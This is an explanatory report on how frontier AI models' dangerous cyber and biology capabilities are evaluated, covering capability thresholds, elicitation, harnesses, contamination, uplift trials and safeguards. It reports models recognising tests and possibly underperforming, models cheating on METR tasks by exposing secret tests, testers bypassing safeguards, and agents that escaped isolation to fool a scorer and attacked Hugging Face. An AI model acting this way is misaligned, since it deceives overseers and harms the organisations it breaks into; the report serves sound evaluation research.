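#### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI's High level covers models that could develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws or help with stealthy intrusions into companies, according to Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models*. Scores on OpenAI's own capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to the same report. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and has since retired those exercises because its models solve nearly all of them.

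A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. It had not yet shown that Astra had the capability, but it paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra met the threshold, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

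Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws published more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's experts then set Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the work for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts later found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

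Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest and never broke into a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts may have seen stronger results because they let Astra use up to 64 helper agents and work for more than a day.

OpenAI therefore had strong evidence that Astra could break into some well-protected systems. Extending that evidence from a browser and an operating system to "many" critical systems took judgement, since the threshold has no number and no definition of how well protected a target must be. Another evaluator could have concluded from Irregular's results that Astra was still only High. OpenAI's caution seems right, because a false alarm here does much less harm than a missed danger. The Zero Energy results later provided some support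 for the second way of reaching the level, as AISI observed the models devising new techniques when given only a goal.

Astra reached the Critical level, but OpenAI still released it on 3 September, with stronger safeguards and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI relied just as much on judgement in its biology decisions. With refusals counted as correct, Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds for the High level. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, though it had not published a rule for how many thresholds a model had to exceed. Astra exceeded none of the four thresholds for the Critical level. OpenAI set three of those four after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting them is difficult.

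#### Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons risk, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones that could be far more destructive. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes SecureBio's virology test among the evidence on CB-1. A high score on this test suggests that a model could help someone solve problems with known laboratory methods, but it is only weak evidence about the ability to invent a weapon.

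The CB-2 decision was harder. Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true if the model saves a skilled team a lot of work but does not enable the team to make a new catastrophic weapon. Nobody can test this directly, because the test would be an attempt to make the weapon. Evaluators have to combine results on safer tasks with expert opinion about which obstacles would remain, and experts can reasonably disagree.

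Anthropic based some later decisions partly on comparisons with models it had already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests on chemical and biological weapons, among other risks, and concludes that the model did not extend capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts from the finding that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Such comparisons save effort and are usually sound, but a general score can hide differences in particular skills, so they should include tests of the separate stages of making a weapon.

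Anthropic separates its findings about a model's abilities from its decision about who may use those abilities. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September models describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra protections that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If outsiders could defeat those protections, the public would have access to many of the abilities Anthropic found in Mythos.

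Critics doubt that such judgements will remain reliable as models improve. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model but thought the process behind it was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. The problem is most obvious in tests meant to rule abilities out. When a model passes all the easier tests, its developer must either build harder ones or rely on expert opinion. In 2026, both OpenAI and AISI had to replace tests that had become too easy for the newest models.

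## When evaluations understate or overstate capability

A score on a dangerous-capability evaluation can understate or overstate what a model can do. It is too low if the testers gave the model poor tools or stopped it early, if the tasks were faulty, or if the model refused or held back. It is too high if the model had seen the answers in training, if it cheated, or if the tasks were easier than the real work they represent. Scores that are too low should worry regulators more, because they can allow a dangerous model to pass without further checks.

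### Scores that are too low

#### Weak elicitation

People keep finding better ways to use a model long after its training ends. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such improvements by converting them into training compute. If a technique raises a model's score as much as training with five times the compute would, its compute-equivalent gain is 5. Most of the techniques surveyed had a gain above 5, and some above 20.

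| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each run, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 | about 0.1% | the same |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Running the model as an agent that can learn from its mistakes | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
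| Generating 100 answers and choosing one with a second model | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |

Each gain applies to particular benchmarks. Teaching a model to use a calculator, for example, does not make it better at every task. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' experiments and had little confidence in any single one. The techniques are also old. Developers now train models to reason and use tools, so a tester who runs a current model with its normal features already gets much of the benefit. The cost is still relevant because fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, so many people besides the developer could afford to make a model more capable after the developer had tested it.

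#### Too little running time

A model's score depends heavily on how many tokens it may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this effect with an 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's suite of shorter hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The lower limit also understated progress between models, since the upward trend in horizons for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

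AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most worrying. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated 20-hour attack on a company network, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work with Irregular. On separate private tests, both organisations found that newer models kept improving at token limits where older ones had mostly levelled off. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same amount, so later gains required more tokens. If each doubling adds 4 percentage points, going from 25 million tokens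 to 50 million adds as much as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, but takes ten times as many extra tokens.

Even so, a single long run is affordable. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600, a small expense for a government or a large developer.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measured the effect of higher limits in other subjects. The table shows the average gain for six models when testers exceeded the limit that published evaluations usually set.

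| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
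| HealthBench (answers to health questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in programming are small partly because the usual token limits are already high. AISI reports that a tenfold increase from only 1 million tokens raised performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench scores hardly changed even with about 600 times as many tokens, probably because models have few ways to check a medical answer. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems.

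Some of these gains depend on generous scoring. The study counted a run as successful if any of the model's submissions was correct, and in half the runs it told the model whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Hackers can often get similar feedback, but most users asking for expert advice cannot.

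The benefit of extra tokens eventually shrinks. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept improving as their token limits rose from 100,000 to 100 million, but the gains shrank until starting a new attempt was more useful than continuing an old one. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that were asked to train other models. On harder tasks, extra tokens helped the agents refine their original strategy but did not lead them to a better one. If a model's score is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a real limit, although different tools might still raise it.

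#### The software around the model

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the task. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions that compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark's makers tested it with two harnesses on the same day. Their standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long games.

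| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores with two harnesses. People usually quote the best score with each, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but these come from different effort settings. When both are run at maximum effort, the Provider Adapter score is still almost 36 points higher, and its runs cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000. Astra also scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

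OpenAI had found a similar effect on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the game went on. The model had to work out each game repeatedly as a result. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

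Comparisons between models can be very misleading if the harnesses differ. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. This was still far better than Sol, but the reports exaggerated Astra's lead by about 37 percentage points.

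A standard harness makes it easier to compare models fairly, but to judge danger, evaluators should prefer the harness that gives the best result, because an attacker would probably use it too. OpenAI sells the settings that raised Sol's score in its ordinary service for software developers, so using them requires no special skill.

#### Refusals and recognised tests

Refusals can also lower a score, as they did when Astra was tested on unwritten laboratory knowledge, unless testers use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one with its usual restrictions removed (METR, 2026).

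A model may also recognise that it is taking a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use when asked. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test, and the transcript's score was the share of answers pointing to a test.

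They then calculated how often a model would give a higher score to a randomly chosen test transcript than to a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 76% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each company did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that larger open-weight models detected tests better than smaller ones.

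All six models that judged transcripts from real use rated those written by Claude models as less test-like than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Li and colleagues could only partly correct for this bias. Their method also measures what a model can recognise when asked, not what it considers while doing a task.

Evidence on that second point comes from the reasoning that models write out as they work. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. They also cite Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who found that OpenAI's o3 reasoned about the evaluation after reinforcement learning aimed purely at capability, so developers may produce this behaviour without intending to. Such remarks give only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without writing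 that it has.

A capability result can still be valid when the model recognises the test, because a model that knows a hacking task is an exercise but tries its best still shows what it can do. Recognition is a more serious problem for tests of propensity, or how a model tends to behave, since the model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it expects no real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model behaved as intended, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

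A model could also underperform on purpose. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sometimes do this when testers told them to, but found no evidence that they did it spontaneously. This is reassuring about the models AISI had tested by 2025, but less so about newer models, which are better at recognising tests. Successful underperformance would also be hard to detect.

#### Faulty tasks

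Some low scores come from faulty tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers checked 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the automatic tests required details that the problem description did not mention. In one case, the tests looked for a function with a particular name, so a correct solution failed if it used a different name.

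That makes at least 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which was already close to this limit even though it appears to leave plenty of room for improvement.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but then found similar faults in it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents working under human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. Some of the faults could raise scores. For 4 to 9% of the tasks, the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

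### Scores that are too high

#### Answers seen in training or looked up

Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, which may include a test's questions and answers. This is called contamination. To look for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about SWE-bench Verified over up to 15 turns. Each could reproduce parts of the original solutions or problem descriptions from memory. Claude, for example, quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

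GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned an option that the software's developers had added in a later version. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on the full benchmark. This figure only roughly estimates how much remembered answers raised the score, since the model may have solved some of the 31 by a lucky guess and may have remembered answers to other problems.

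A model with access to files or the internet can also look up an answer during the test. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro. Based on OpenAI's two reviews, they would have scored only 75 to 77% if they had passed every sound task and every task with lenient tests but failed the rest. They must therefore have passed some tasks on which a good solution would normally fail, and looking up the accepted answer is one way to do that.

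Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports a test by Cursor, which makes programming tools. Cursor found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions used a fix retrieved from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked those sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The report is second-hand, and Cursor has a competing model, though that model's score dropped by a similar amount. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives some independent support. It reports that the ratings company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding models that copied solutions from project histories.

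#### Cheating

Models also raise their scores by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its usual agent program. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

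METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

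Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure may understate its capability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success treats an answer obtained by cheating as evidence of skill. Excluding such runs avoids both assumptions, but doing so removed all the data on several of the long tasks that METR most needed. Even the lowest estimate may be too high if some cheating went undetected. METR considers none of the three estimates reliable. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not much more capable than the best existing models.

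Cheating can still be evidence of a different skill. Extracting hidden source code is poor evidence that a model can write the requested program, but some evidence that it can obtain protected information. An evaluator who records only a failure would lose that evidence.

#### Tasks cleaner than real work

Test tasks usually have a clear goal and a quick, automatic way to check the result, but real work often has neither. In ARC Prize's games, for example, the goals are fixed and the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize says this does not represent the complexity of the real world. Similarly, the simulated networks on which models have succeeded had no defenders trying to stop them.

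Nobody can easily measure how much this raises scores on dangerous tasks, because a realistic test would often cause the harm itself. Differences between ordinary kinds of work give some idea of how large the effect could be. In January 2026, METR noted that time horizons were similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, an 11.3-hour software horizon would correspond to 7 to 17 minutes of screen work. The ratio has probably changed since, because developers have worked hard on this skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims the best results so far in operating computers and browsers.

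### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. Their scores then show that they have at least the ability the test requires, but not how far they exceed it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a better model could only match that score. Willison reports OpenAI figures of 42.4% for Astra on ExploitGym, up from 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so that test can still measure improvement.

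Time horizons become unreliable for the same reason. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In simplified form, the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which P is 50%), and b determines how quickly P falls as t increases.

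METR's suite has few tasks long enough to test the best models. In January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took a human 8 hours or more. Suppose all 31 take exactly 8 hours and b is 1. A model with a horizon of 32 hours would pass 80% of them, or about 25, and a model with a horizon of 64 hours would pass 89%, or about 28. Doubling the horizon therefore adds only about three passes, and luck, a few faulty tasks or a little cheating could easily change the result by as much. If a model passed every task, the data would set no upper limit on its horizon.

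In March 2026, METR reported that fitting other reasonable curves to its results would shorten the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. It also reported that none of its tasks took longer than 30 hours, and it calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A lack of long tasks also limits AISI's suite of shorter hacking tasks, the longest of which takes a person 12 hours. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, even with only 2.5 million tokens.

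Faulty tasks can hide a benchmark's saturation by keeping scores below 100% even when models have solved nearly all the sound problems. SWE-bench Verified had few sound problems left to solve, which could largely explain why its best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A regulator who saw those scores might have concluded that progress in programming itself was slowing.

### What the remedies recover

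Fine-tuning a model before the test helps with weak elicitation and refusals. Developers can train a copy of the model on examples of the task, or train it to use the necessary tools. Davidson and colleagues report low costs in their survey, which suggests that any large developer could afford this. Fine-tuning should also make it harder for a model to underperform deliberately, because the training rewards correct answers. It works less well where nobody has good examples, as with a new kind of weapon. It can also overstate what a user could do with a model that only the developer can fine-tune.

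More tokens and better harnesses reveal abilities that restrictive tests miss. AISI now tests leading models at several token limits and wants evaluators to report a curve instead of a single score. The curve shows whether performance was still rising and what attackers with small and large budgets could achieve. AISI also describes cost per success, a measure proposed by Irregular. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high at very low token limits because almost nothing succeeds, falls as the limit rises, and rises again when most of the extra tokens are spent on attempts that still fail.

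A safety margin allows for improvements that testers cannot yet try. Davidson and colleagues suggest applying protective measures before a model reaches the capability level considered dangerous, and their figures give a rough idea of how large the margin should be. On the benchmark-based scale of Ho and colleagues, a fivefold increase in training compute adds about 0.27 units, a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and a twentyfold increase adds about half that distance. A margin of this size is probably too large for general ability, since most techniques help with only some tasks, but it may be too small for a skill that someone sets out to improve. A larger margin also delays or restricts a greater number of harmless models.

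Reading transcripts, the full records of what a model did, helps evaluators catch both underestimates and overestimates of capability. OpenAI found the faults in the ARC-AGI-3 harness this way, and METR could produce its three estimates for Sol only because it identified the runs with cheating. AI agents can now do much of the reading, as they did in the review of SWE-Bench Pro, though human engineers found more broken tasks than the agents did.

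The method depends on records that don't conceal what the model is doing. METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training its models against their written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR also says it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Outside replication guards against a developer's mistakes and its interest in a particular result. It is most convincing when the second group uses different tasks, as Irregular and AISI did with their private hacking tests. Two groups that run the same contaminated benchmark may agree and both be wrong. Relying on the developer for access also limits an outside group's independence. METR saw confidential material about Sol, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR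 says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

New, private tasks reduce contamination and again leave room for scores to rise. Cutting off access to the internet and project histories prevents a model from looking up answers but makes the test somewhat less realistic, so evaluators could run it with and without that access.

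Retesting a model after release can reveal what nobody knew when it was first tested. OpenAI tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without changing the model, and it audited SWE-bench Verified a year and a half after publishing the benchmark. Tests are also worth repeating when prices fall, because higher token limits become more affordable. If a new test reveals a danger, a company that runs the model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw the model. It can't do this for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the safety margin for such a model has to be large enough before release.

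## From measured capability to harm in the world

Even a perfectly accurate capability score would leave much of the risk unknown, because harm also depends on who can use the model, what obstacles they face and what the model does without being asked. OpenAI's explanation of its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra separated two routes to severe cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised action itself. Capability leads to harm on the first route through uplift, the extra ability the model gives those people, and on the second through propensity, the model's tendency to take such action.

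### Bottlenecks

A harmful project usually has several stages, and an attacker has to complete all of them. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the project is the product of the chances of passing each stage. If a model makes success certain at a stage that people already pass 90% of the time, the overall chance rises by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The same help at a stage that people pass 5% of the time would raise it by a factor of 20. A high test score is therefore most worrying when the tested stage is the one people are most likely to fail.

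Evaluators can only guess from a model's score which stage that is, but an uplift trial can find out.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without human guidance in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

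The five tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and they used a virus that does not cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

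| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (planned main comparison) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | not stated |
| A typical task (estimated afterwards from pooled data) | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Only four people with models and five without completed the core tasks, so chance could easily have decided which group came out ahead. Two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order. Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis that allowed for differences in difficulty and skill. It gave an 85.5% probability that models help with a typical task of this kind. This is weaker evidence than a planned comparison would provide, because they devised the analysis after the results were in.

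Other results also point to a modest benefit. The model group grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of it got through 21 of the 22 tracked steps. But the clearest gain was in growing cells, which 55.3% of the internet group could already do, so even perfect help would have raised that rate by a factor of only 1.8. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for it. The model group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

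#### What the trial can exclude

The trial makes it very unlikely that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virus-makers within eight weeks. Four of 77 participants succeeded, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 1 to 13% for the success rate. The pooled estimate also makes it unlikely that these models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by more than 2.6.

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference, but their result does not rule out a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% in a survey. The observed rates were much lower, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

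The trial also does not show how much a model helps someone with training. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which a novice often cannot. People who used the models more did not do better. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work, though a picture might have helped a model find the fault. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A determined attacker might learn to use a model better than the students did after four hours of instruction, or might have longer than the trial's eight weeks.

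Real projects are harder in other ways. Participants in the trial had an equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain the materials, and did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. A model might or might not help someone with the obstacles that the trial removed.

#### The gap between written tests and laboratory work

The models available to participants included OpenAI's o3, which had scored about twice as high as expert virologists on a difficult written test. Yet people who could consult it hardly ever completed the core tasks. The test measured how well the model answered questions written by experts, whereas a novice in the laboratory had to notice the problem, describe it, judge the answer and carry it out by hand.

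*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much more uplift on work done at a computer. Across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices did not get the full benefit of the models' ability. Ratios of accuracy and of completed laboratory work are not strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the benefit is lost when the work is physical.

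In December 2025, the UK's science ministry (DSIT) said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that models were already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. The control group in the Hong trial is a useful check on such claims because more than half of its members grew cells successfully without any model, although experts had expected this to be difficult.

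Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer systems make fewer errors in the sequence work that held participants back. A regulator judging a current model has a trial of much weaker models and scores on written tests, which overstated practical help at least once, and neither is a good basis for assuming that uplift is still small.

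### What people can do without the model

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a model available and the risk without it. It depends on alternatives such as textbooks, search engines, hired experts and other models. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy range does not by itself measure uplift, because human specialists can break into company networks too. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not test how much the models could help a human attacker.

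For a skilled attacker, the main benefit may be cheaper labour. A typical successful run took about 43 hours and cost $429 with the older GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15 hours and $168 with the newer model. At these prices, an attacker could try many more targets. But Mathur reports that AISI also said a real attacker would need to gain initial access, get around the model's safeguards and evade any security team monitoring for attacks.

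The risk a model adds increasingly depends on which other models people could use instead. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If that pattern holds, a company that withholds a model with dangerous cyber abilities delays wide access to similar abilities by about half a year.

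Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a large change. If ten releases in a row each give attackers 10% more help than the last, each looks harmless by this standard, but together they multiply the help by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A regulator therefore needs to compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any such models existed, as well as with its predecessor.

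Uplift leads to harm only if someone wants to use it, and capability tests don't measure how many people do, how skilled they are, or how much damage they could cause. Many people already make a living from computer crime, while very few have tried to cause a pandemic, so the same proportional uplift would probably cause harm more often in hacking than in biology. In biology, the risk depends on a handful of people, whose number and skill nobody knows well, and on the much greater damage that one success could do.

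### Open weights, safeguards and internal use

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would get the same test score with their protections off, but an ordinary customer can get less help with dangerous tasks from Fable. The table compares three ways of giving access to a single model.

| | Open weights | Public service behind safeguards | Internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone with suitable hardware | Customers, sometimes after identity checks | Staff and the agents they run |
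| Protection against misuse | Users can remove it | Refusals, automatic filters and monitoring | Few potential users |
| If a danger comes to light | Downloaded copies remain in use | The company can tighten safeguards or withdraw the model | The company can stop using it |
| Main remaining danger | Misuse by anyone, with no monitoring | Users who get around the safeguards | Theft, and unrequested action by the model |

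Safeguards reduce misuse but don't end it. According to DSIT, AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for a later generation, roughly a 40-fold increase. They could still get past the protections of every system they tested. A delay of hours will deter casual users more than patient ones, although repeated attempts also give a company more chances to notice and close the account.

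Developers of open-weight models can try to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the models have fewer dangerous abilities for users to unlock. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for protein models, removing the hazardous abilities while leaving others, but that someone with the missing data might be able to restore them by fine-tuning. It also tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild a published biological tool from limited information. To the extent that they can, restricting who may download the tool gives less protection.

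Internal use looks like the safest of the three if misuse is the only concern. But developers often run internal models with fewer safeguards and more freedom, which matters for the second route to harm.

### Defenders

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. A model that finds a security hole reduces risk if the software's owner hears of it first and fixes it in time. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by urging organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to take offline any old systems they cannot repair or monitor. He acknowledged that the advice was not new. Many organisations have not followed it, and the same model is more dangerous to them than to those that have.

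Safeguards can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, was investigating an attack by AI agents in July 2026, the protections on leading American models impeded the work. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the company turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A filter that cannot tell investigators from intruders can make a model harder to misuse but also increase the damage from attacks by slowing the response. A full account of the risk from open weights should include their usefulness to defenders in cases like this.

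The balance between attack and defence differs between fields. A company can install a software patch in hours, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. A capability that in principle helps attackers and defenders equally can still favour attackers where the defence is slow.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents when they attacked Hugging Face. No user had asked for the attack. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation.

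On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on the exploit test ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Faults in the test had made some tasks impossible. The agents began working together to fool the automatic scorer and looked for clues about how it worked, which Hugging Face seemed likely to have. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face's servers.

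METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined it because they expected it to help the group. The incident shows that the agents were willing to break into a company's systems, but METR did not investigate whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

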